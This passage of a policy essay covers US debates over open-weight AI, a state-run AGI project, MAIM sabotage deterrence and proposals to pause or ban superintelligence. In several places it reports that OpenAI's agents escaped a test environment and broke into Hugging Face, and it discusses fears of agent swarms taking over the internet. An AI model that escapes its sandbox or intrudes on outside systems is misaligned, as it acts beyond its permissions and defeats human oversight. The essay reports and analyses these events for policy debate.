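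The chairmen warn that people can strip away GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, but they also ask for American models with the same weakness and don't resolve the tension. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) called for stronger American open-weight alternatives and then described a "troubling trend" of extremists turning to AI models without safety guardrails.

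Some of their complaints do depend on nationality. An American model would be less likely to contain Beijing's censorship, and its developer would answer to American courts. It might also have better safeguards, as the American models in the 2025 government test did. Stronger safeguards would help against people who use the model unaltered, but they may only make more work for the first person who removes them by altering the weights, since that person can share the altered model with others.

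### Openness below a threshold

Many safety advocates do not oppose open weights in general. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that open release had brought large benefits, but that the risks could come to outweigh them for some highly capable models. People who hold this view would welcome an open American model that summarises Airbnb's support calls, but object to publishing one that could help cause a catastrophe.

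Finding out where a model falls requires testing it as an attacker would use it, with its safeguards removed. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Such a test can miss methods that attackers discover later, but it is much more informative than checking whether an unaltered model refuses harmful requests.

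Briefly delaying the release of a model's weights is a weaker precaution. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave security partners some time to prepare, but anyone could remove the safeguards once the weights were released.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal comes closest to a compromise between hawks and safety advocates, because it would require a model to pass an independent evaluation before release. The institute thinks some models are both strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, though it concedes they may be hard to find. A general-purpose model with weak hacking skills might qualify, but an AI that writes good software has to understand how software fails, and that knowledge is also useful for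 hacking.

If Chinese open models keep improving, the range could disappear, and the two camps would have to choose. A hawk who cares most about market share would probably match the Chinese releases, and a safety advocate would accept losing customers to them. The FRONTIER Act as it stands would not settle the matter, because an emergency order suspending a model could not delete copies already downloaded. Open weights would have to be checked before release, which is closer to the licensing that accelerationists fear than anything in the California or New York laws.

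## A government project to build AGI

Private companies build the most advanced American AI models, and most disputes between hawks and safety advocates are about what those companies should be allowed to do. Some hawks want the federal government to fund, direct or build AGI, following the example of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Most safety advocates dislike this idea, but some think one well-guarded project would be safer than several companies racing each other.

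### From subsidy to state control

People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI may mean any of three arrangements. In the one with the least government involvement, companies would go on building AI, and the government would give them money and first claim on scarce supplies. In a consortium, companies and the government would pool computers and researchers, and officials would have a say in how to use the result. In a state-run project, the government would own the computers, direct the researchers and decide when to train or use a model. The original Manhattan Project was itself a mixture, with the Army in charge and DuPont and other companies building and running many of the plants.

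The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. Its first recommendation that year, which appears in the USCC's *Recommendations*, was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission suggested two specific steps:

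- **Contracts.** Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide the money.
- **Priority.** The defense secretary would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the government's system for rationing industrial supplies. If a factory had an order for transformers from an online retailer and a DX-rated order from an AI project, it would have to fill the DX order first.

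Despite its name, the proposal is at the mild end of the range, because companies would still build the AI and neither step calls for a secret laboratory. The priority rating is vague. If it covered most chips and data-centre equipment, the companies with DX orders would mainly be competing with one another. The rating depends on the Defense Production Act. Biden also used the act to make developers report large training runs, which is a much smaller intervention than deciding whose orders a factory fills first.

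In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He imagined something like a consortium, in which the leading developers and cloud companies would work with the government as large contractors work with the Pentagon, and the core researchers would move to a secure site.

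The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted more direct control. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, recommends several "moonshot" programmes at once, on the theory that AGI depends on more than hardware and the country can afford several attempts. One would be a computing cluster on a military base, led by a general and overseen by the president's AI czar. A steering committee would spend six months organising the effort, as a committee of scientists had done for radar and the atomic bomb in 1940. The memo recommends that the government clarify its own role and that of AI companies, but does not settle whether to nationalise the companies.

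*America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is mostly about how to protect a government AGI project from spies and saboteurs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is about the safeguards a project would need in the most extreme case, where the government has taken direct control of AGI development.

### The commission's evidence

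Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters in 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report and found only a few references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

The report did claim that the two countries were "neck and neck", according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but it referred to emerging technologies in general. Lovely pointed out that China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which sounds like ordinary industrial policy. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than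 the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens.

He also found basic errors in the report. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model. Its definition of AGI required systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but also said they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that merely matched people would meet only the first part of that definition, so Congress would not know when the project had succeeded.

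Lovely's criticism of the evidence matters more than the errors, since the commission could misname a chatbot and still be right about China. His own evidence is also limited. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT's release, and the commission may have had classified information that it could not publish. But the commission was asking Congress to start a race, so it should have given the public some reason to think that China was already in one.

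The SCSP memo at least names two Chinese programmes that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Their existence shows that China supports AGI research, but it is weak evidence of a crash programme, which would need far more computing power than a research institute usually has. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* concludes that a shortage of resources and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete "along other axes of progress".

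### The commission's later reports

The commission did not publicly repeat its AGI recommendation in 2025, although one of that year's ten key recommendations, on advanced technology competition with China, was in a classified annex. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) instead proposed a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, with significant federal funding for quantum computing.

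Lovely might have recognised the commission's justification for that goal. The commission presumed that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Secrecy is plausible for a code-breaking programme. But if the commission treats a lack of visible evidence as a sign of concealment, hardly anything could show that China is not racing.

On AI, the 2025 list concentrated on chips. It proposed that Chinese customers could only rent certain advanced chips through the cloud, with American suppliers verifying their identities and reporting suspicious use. The list came from a body of China hawks, but this proposal resembles the monitored rentals in the safety essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety*.

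The USCC published its next report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), on 18 November 2026. Its chapter on AI is about China's attempt to control every stage of the technology "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the main proposals among the report's 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI project. The proposals include independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and a requirement that companies selling advanced chips to China first show that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity that America needs.

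As far as the public record shows, the idea was dropped. The commission has not publicly explained why, but its other work suggests a reason. *Two Loops*, a USCC research paper from March 2026, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on Chinese open models and factories. It warns that China could gain an advantage by using AI throughout its industry and collecting the resulting data, even if export controls keep it short of the best chips. In announcing a glossary of AI terms, the USCC described the two countries as having "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won". If that is right, reaching AGI first would not necessarily win the competition China has entered.

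The commission also has less reason to be alarmed about computing power. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that the commission still sees a significant gap between the United States and China, mostly because of American export restrictions.

### Security, scale and command

Hawks who want a state project have three main arguments. The first is security. A company can hire good guards and engineers, but it probably cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, especially while hurrying to release products. The government can vet staff, isolate networks and use what its own spies learn. The Gladstone report adds that cheap attacks could disable today's data centres for months, partly because replacement parts are hard to get and many come from China. This is a good argument for government help with security, but the government could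 provide that help without building the model itself.

Secure projects also lose staff. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Many of them would have trouble getting a security clearance. Some might return to China and work for companies there, which would work against the project's aim of beating China.

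The argument from scale has weakened since 2024. In written testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year. That is more than twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was roughly $30 billion in today's money. Chan thinks the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and a race to AGI were all that mattered. Companies still need electricity and permits, and the SCSP memo suggests the government could provide these more quickly on a military base. But the government can lease them the land without running their research.

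Command is harder for a government to provide from outside the company. Someone will have to decide whether to train a system that might be uncontrollable, and whether to use a working superintelligence against another country. Aschenbrenner thought it absurd to leave such decisions to the unelected chief executive of a start-up. Many safety advocates would agree, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence that companies do not always have their systems under control.

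### A declared race, secrecy and concentrated power

A state project would signal to Beijing that Washington was racing to build AGI, and Rendall and colleagues fear this could draw China into the race. China already has some reason to worry because American companies are trying to build AGI. But Chinese officials can tell themselves that OpenAI's motives are commercial, which they would find much harder to believe about a government project.

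Secrecy would keep safety research from the people who need it. Researchers at a classified site who learned how to detect when a model is lying might not be able to tell Chinese developers, or even other American ones. Outside auditors would need clearances, and employees who went public with a warning could go to prison. States generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress lets them, so California's SB 53 might stop protecting people from frontier AI when it became most dangerous.

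The worry about power applies whoever is president. A government that wants to ignore an election or a court ruling has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse. If AI could do their work, and one small group commanded the only superintelligence, that group would need far fewer people to cooperate. Competition between companies makes it harder for anyone to gain such a monopoly. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively opposes centralisation mainly for this reason.

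A hawk can reply that companies also concentrate power and that voters cannot remove Sam Altman. Congress could put a state project under several officials, none of whom could act alone, and give its own members full access. Congress would have to do this before the project succeeded, and the president (Trump until January 2029) would probably object, preferring sole command.

### The safety case for centralising

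Some safety advocates see advantages in a single project, which would mean fewer racers, fewer targets for spies and one place to apply safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* discusses the last of these. A government that controlled the only project could slow or stop a training run without worrying that another American company would carry on. With several companies, a safeguard adopted by one would not apply to the others.

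In the race model, having fewer racers can reduce the chance of disaster by widening the leader's lead. Suppose two American developers have capabilities of 1 and 0.95, a Chinese developer has 0.7, and all three have an enmity of 0.6. The leader is 0.05 ahead, so it can choose a safety level of at most 0.05/0.6, or about 0.08, and the chance of disaster is about 92 per cent. If the American developers merged, their lead would be 0.3, safety would rise to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50 per cent. Even if the merger raised the Chinese developer's enmity to 1, the chance of disaster would be only 70 per cent.

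But if the American companies' enmity towards each other is only 0.1, the leader can choose safety of 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, without a merger. Merging then gains nothing, and does harm if it makes Beijing more hostile. A law binding both companies would also look less like a bid for dominance than a merger would.

Centralising AGI development in one government project also makes safety depend on one set of managers. Everyone benefits if they take safety seriously, but if they don't, there is no American rival with better safety practices to compare the project with, and outsiders may not find out. Safety advocates who like the idea in principle therefore need to say who would run the project and what would happen if that person ignored their advice.

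### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 three people with close ties to the technology industry and to safety research argued that a crash project would provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt founded the think tank behind the SCSP memo, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, reasons as follows:

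1. A country that controlled the only superintelligence could dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the superintelligence, it could get everyone killed.
2. Its rivals would therefore suffer whether the project succeeded or failed.
3. They would probably see it coming, because very large data centres use enormous amounts of power and give off heat that satellites can detect.
4. They could sabotage it. They might begin by spying and covertly corrupting training runs, then attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre.
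5. Each government knows this, so none should make an open bid for superintelligence.

The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers. They argue that supporters of a Manhattan Project wrongly assume rivals would "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" when they could act to stop it.

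"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes making the threat of sabotage more stable by having governments explain in advance what would provoke it, and by building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also recommends keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and manufacturing more chips in the United States. A security hawk could support most of this, but would find it hard to accept that China may sabotage American data centres and that America should not try to become invulnerable.

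A rival's threat to sabotage the project is believable only if the rival would gain by carrying it out. Let L be the rival's loss if the project finishes, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and K the rival's expected loss from attacking, including the risk of war. The rival gains by attacking if qL is greater than K. If L is 100, q is 0.5 and K is 30, attacking prevents an expected loss of 50 and causes one of 30, so the threat is believable. If the country building AGI moves its computers underground and keeps backups elsewhere, q might fall to 0.2. Attacking would then prevent an expected loss of only 20, so the rival would not attack.

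MAIM conflicts with the main hawkish argument for a state project. Aschenbrenner and the Gladstone report call for making American AI much harder to steal or sabotage, but MAIM's deterrence works only if American AI remains vulnerable to sabotage. The SCSP memo proposed strong defences for American systems along with options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile ones. If the United States achieved both, only China would be deterred. China could foresee this, which would give it a reason to attack before the defences were finished.

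Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also depends on detection, which is difficult. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether the model inside is about to become superintelligent or is answering customers' questions. Better algorithms leave no heat signature. A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence, or bomb an ordinary data centre by mistake. MAIM would require a country to strike a nuclear-armed country first, on a guess, which is harder than retaliating after an unmistakable attack, as nuclear deterrence requires.

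Sabotage also only delays a project. It destroys equipment, but the researchers and their knowledge survive, so a determined country can start again. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that the delay is valuable and that an uneasy balance is better than an all-out race. That seems reasonable if both governments are cautious and understand each other's intentions. If they are not cautious, MAIM may give them a new reason for war without preventing the project.

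### What the government has done

In November 2025, the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission through an executive order that described it as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, and to train AI models there that speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology. It did not set a goal of building AGI.

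The government may still get the hardware for a bigger effort. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. If its chips run at the same speed as the 35,000 licensed for export to G42, the machine could do enough computation to train a frontier model, as California defines one, in about 12 days, compared with 33 days for G42's chips. To turn the machine into an AGI project, the government would have to change its purpose and recruit a few hundred researchers who now work for private companies.

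The administration has meanwhile found that it can command those companies without owning them. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump asked developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The same month, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public, and the government asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of both parties demanded to know the department's legal basis, and a legal technology company sued.

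This was a limited form of government command, since it came after the companies had built the models and gave officials no control over training. Trump also signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. That makes the government a bigger customer, much as the commission's proposed contracts would have, but doesn't commit it to a race for AGI.

On 4 October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. The force may be little more than an AI task force, since Trump has ordered that AI be renamed "Super Intelligence". Putting the intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a matter of spying and national defence. To become even the mildest kind of AGI project, the force would need money from Congress and a mandate to pursue AGI. A state-run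 project would also need its own computing power and researchers.

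## Pausing or prohibiting superintelligence

Between July and September 2026, employees of AI companies, the head of Anthropic and two members of Congress asked the federal government to help slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the country could not have a moratorium, though most of these people had not proposed one.

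### Four proposals

In American politics, "pausing AI" can mean any of the following:

| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would end | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing the pace (Amodei's plan) | Nothing outright, but companies would improve their models more slowly | No fixed date | American companies, then other democracies, then China if possible |
| Temporary pause (the Sanders–Casar bill) | Training and release of new advanced models | When a new federal department has its staff and its safety rules | The United States alone |
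| Conditional prohibition (the Statement on Superintelligence) | Superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Unspecified |
| Permanent ban (also in the Sanders–Casar bill) | Superintelligence, and systems that could help create it | Only if Congress repealed it | The United States alone |

A pause would immediately stop the most work, because it covers any large model, even one meant for ordinary uses. A ban on superintelligence would still let a company build a better translation model. It would be harder to decide whether the ban covers a better coding assistant, since AI companies use coding assistants to build their next models.

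Some people want a pause as broad as the Sanders–Casar one, but with no end date and China included. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium".

### What the statement, the letter and the essays ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. They include Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

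Such different people could probably agree because the sentence leaves so much open. It does not name the governments that should impose the prohibition or specify who would judge whether scientists agree. But it does put the burden of proof on developers, because the prohibition stays if scientists remain divided.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026 from people in the AI industry, asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI doing the research that leads to its own successors. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist,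 Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories wanted to prepare ways to coordinate a slowdown later, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Reece (2026) quotes their view that the world might need "the option to buy time". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because no company could risk slowing down alone.

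Six weeks later, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet.

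Amodei saw little sense in the pause some people proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative, so researchers could now make good use of extra time. He also raised the possibility of a global pause but thought an agreement unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. In the meantime, he wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

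In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI development and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds ever better versions of itself.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

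Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further in late September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. People who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

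The House version covers any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is a tenth of California's threshold. A Texan company with 2,000 H200 chips could reach the House threshold in about five months, but would need about four years to reach California's. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, this rule would stop a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous behavior.

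The permanent ban depends on a definition of superintelligence that has already changed. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, their summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That would have included AGI. The bill they introduced covers AI that exceeds people at most tasks, or that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a higher threshold, AI that outperforms everyone at essentially everything, so AI could meet the bill's definition years before it meets the Statement's.

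Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Replies from Johnson and Trump

Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, which he thought would make the United States lose its edge over China. He also said AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and should do so themselves if they wanted to, WYSO reported.

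Johnson told the companies to slow down voluntarily, which is a poor answer to the industry's letter. Its signatories asked for government help because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors.

Trump replied on Truth Social on 14 September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He presumably meant that the request was absurd, but the request could equally show that the executives take the danger seriously. A more cynical explanation is that they expect the rules to hurt their competitors more. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, so he has rejected slowing down with other countries as well as alone.

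### How a halt could hand China the lead

If the United States has a one-year lead over China and pauses alone, a one-year pause uses up the lead and a three-year pause puts China two years ahead.

Nobody knows in advance how long a conditional halt will last, which is also a problem. If the United States alone adopted the Statement's prohibition and scientists took three years to agree that superintelligence was safe, China would again be two years ahead. If the consensus had to include Chinese scientists, Beijing might be able to prolong the halt by pressing them to keep disagreeing while Chinese companies caught up. The Sanders–Casar pause would last until the new department had a full staff, so senators who liked the pause could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

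Some critics of the race argument accept part of this objection. Bauschard doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims, but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

An American slowdown might slow Chinese developers too. *America First*, a Substack post in mtslive, notes that American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of learning from American models through distillation. If much of China's progress comes from distillation, China would slow down without a treaty. The writer calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

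If China moved at half its normal speed during an American pause, a one-year American lead would last two years instead of one. But Chinese developers could keep learning from models that American companies had already released, so they might not slow down until they had nearly caught up. They could not overtake American companies by copying them, which makes a short pause less risky than hawks suggest. The United States would still lose most of its lead.

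The essay also suggests that American companies could keep the lead by slowing their public releases while continuing to improve their models internally. This would do little to prevent a loss of control. The models that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test environment, so keeping a model off the market would not prevent a similar escape.

### What a conditional halt depends on

Supporters of restrictions reply that most of the proposals are conditional. Amodei would slow development only as far as the American lead allows, and the industry's letter asks for tools that governments might never use. The hawks' objection therefore applies mainly to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would restrict American companies whatever China did.

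The Statement on Superintelligence is also conditional, but its conditions are scientific agreement and public support, neither of which concerns China, so it doesn't answer the hawks' objection. A prohibition that took effect only when China adopted one would answer that objection completely, but it would do nothing until then, and Trump's position makes such an agreement harder to reach.

The other reply is that if the United States stayed ahead of China by building a superintelligence it could not control, Americans would be among the victims. This is a strong argument against cutting precautions to win, but a weaker one for stopping alone, because a system that escaped in China could harm Americans too. An American halt would remove the danger from American laboratories, but it might allow developers outside Washington's authority to build superintelligence first.

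The same reasoning gives Beijing a motive to stop, since China would itself suffer if it caused an accident. That motive might not be enough to make China keep a bargain.

### China critics who want restrictions

Bannon is as hostile to Beijing as almost anyone in American politics, yet he signed the Statement. On 15 September he also called for restrictions on AI at an event in Washington that Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) identifies as the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders spoke there too.

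A person can consistently be hawkish on China and support pausing or prohibiting superintelligence, because building it first would not defeat China if nobody could control it. Josh Hawley, who has tried to cut AI ties with China, also wants restrictions at home. On 11 November 2026 he became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centres, according to *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026).

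Hawks who take this position still need an answer for what happens if Chinese developers carry on. Krueger thinks the answer is a "hardwired" pause, which he and 26 other researchers propose. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Even if someone smuggled these chips into China, nobody could use them to build anything more advanced. Krueger says the pause would not require trusting China and that governments could find more than 99.9 per cent of existing AI chips.

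A halt to chip production might appeal to security hawks, because the United States and its allies already control much of the chip supply. But Huawei sells its own AI chips in China, so the halt would have to include Huawei's suppliers. That would require either Beijing's consent or some way of forcing China to stop.

### Safety advocates who oppose a pause

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons:

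- Authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.
- The benefits of AI are very large.
- Companies can build AI safely, and Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

If every country paused, including China, no authoritarian state could get ahead, but patients would still wait longer for new medicines. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If not, China is not his decisive objection. The blogger also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or would realise in time if it could not.

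Amodei's argument about extra time supports a pause more than he admits. If current models are so informative, researchers could study them during a pause too. He might answer that each new generation reveals problems the last one did not have, so researchers would eventually run out of useful things to learn from the old models. That is plausible, but it is an objection to a very long pause, not to one lasting a year.

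Amodei also runs Anthropic, which was preparing to go public when he published his first essay, as The Indian Express noted. A halt would hurt the company more than audits would. His interests are a reason to want a more detailed safety case from him, though they don't prove him wrong.

Amodei and supporters of a pause disagree less about AI that builds AI. He wants a speed limit on it, and Casar says the bill would ban it. A law that let AI assist researchers but required people to direct the work might satisfy Amodei, though probably not Casar.

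### What polls show about a pause

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. But a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want anything from better testing to a permanent ban.

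Public First asked more directly about a pause in a September poll for Politico of more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the United States. Respondents could agree either that AI was already advanced enough and further development should pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because of the benefits. Depending on the country, 45 to 51 per cent chose the pause and 31 to 40 per cent chose to continue. Among Americans who had voted for Trump in 2024, 44 per cent chose the pause and 40 per cent chose to continue, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Nearly half of Trump voters also said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

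Support is much lower for stopping altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI. Most preferred to slow down, but most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too, which is roughly what Amodei hopes chip controls will achieve.

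Polls that set caution against beating China usually find a large majority for caution:

- In December 2025, 8 in 10 of 1,001 registered voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
- In June 2024, 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The sample was 1,040 people.
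- In September 2023, 63 per cent of 1,118 people said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, commissioned the 2023 and 2024 polls. The wording probably helped its side. Hardly anyone opposes being careful, and a voter who wanted only safety tests could choose the careful answer without supporting a pause. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the Future of Life Institute's polling found 64 per cent agreement with its Statement, against 5 per cent for the status quo. That poll came closer to asking about prohibition, but it also came from the campaign's organisers.

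Few of these questions offer a choice between an American pause and an American lead. Krueger cites a poll in which 70 per cent of Democrats wanted American companies to pause unilaterally until Congress acted, and he says most Americans agree despite competition from China. But such a pause might be short, and people might answer differently if they expected it to let China overtake the United States. Still, the AP-NORC poll gives hawks reason to worry. About 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China.

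### What the November votes show

Krueger reads the midterms as a vote for pausing AI. He notes that Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on building data centres, and that Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, a Republican, also called for a moratorium and won re-election. He says 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports a lower figure of about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45, and attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

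Either count shows that data centres are unpopular, but people can oppose them without wanting a pause. If new data centres were banned, companies could still train models in the ones they have, and a pause on training would still let them build data centres to run existing models. A town that rejects a data centre may also be content for it to be built in another state, where it would train the same model. The exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor also does not distinguish opposition to data centres from support for a pause.

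The votes could still slow AI indirectly. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at OakNorth, told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on schedule through 2028, but that restrictions could make later projects slower and more expensive. Investors were more worried, and two days after the election the Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent and Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent.

Some Democrats treated the result as a mandate. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the House bill, wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Conservatives again answered with the China argument. Smith (2026) wrote in *Democrats Want America to Hit Pause on AI* that Beijing must be delighted.

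Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, called in September for immediate congressional action consistent with what leading figures in AI were saying about slowing down. His position is closer to Amodei's plan than to Ansari's. The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if every Senate Democrat then supported it, the bill would need the votes of four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override Trump's veto.

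## Agreements with China and whether they can be verified

The hawks' main objection to slowing down is that China would carry on. An agreement binding both countries ought to answer that objection, but many hawks reject this option too, because they doubt that Beijing would comply or that Washington would find out in time if it didn't.

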